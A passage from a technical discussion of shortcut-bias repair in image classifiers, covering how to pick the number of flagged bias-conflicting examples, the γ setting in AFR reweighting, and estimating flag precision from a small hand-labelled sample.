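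Comparing several sizes requires a way to measure success. Worst-group accuracy needs shortcut labels. Ordinary validation accuracy may fall after a successful repair if the validation set has the same shortcut as the training set, and the user would then conclude that no repair was best. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023), for example, takes equal numbers of correctly classified and misclassified examples from each class, about 30 of each on Waterbirds and nearly 700 on CelebA. These numbers were chosen so that the true groups would be roughly balanced, which somebody without shortcut labels couldn't check.

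Methods that avoid setting the number of flagged images directly still require the user to choose another setting. Fazla and Hashemi's clustering requires the size of the whole subset, and Kumar's test requires the strength of the blur. AFR retrains the last layer on held-out data, weighting each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability of the correct label, with a correction for class size. It needs no cut-off, but the user has to choose γ. At γ = 0 it only balances the classes, as Hill and colleagues point out, and larger values move more weight to the examples the model gets wrong.

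For fine-tuning, the fixed setting of 100 images per class and three detectors is a reasonable default when the bias is probably strong. If the shortcut is visible in the flagged images, the user can label a random sample of them by hand to estimate precision, the share that are bias-conflicting. With 50 labels, an estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a set that is mostly bias-aligned, which should be smaller, from one that is almost entirely bias-conflicting, which can probably be larger.
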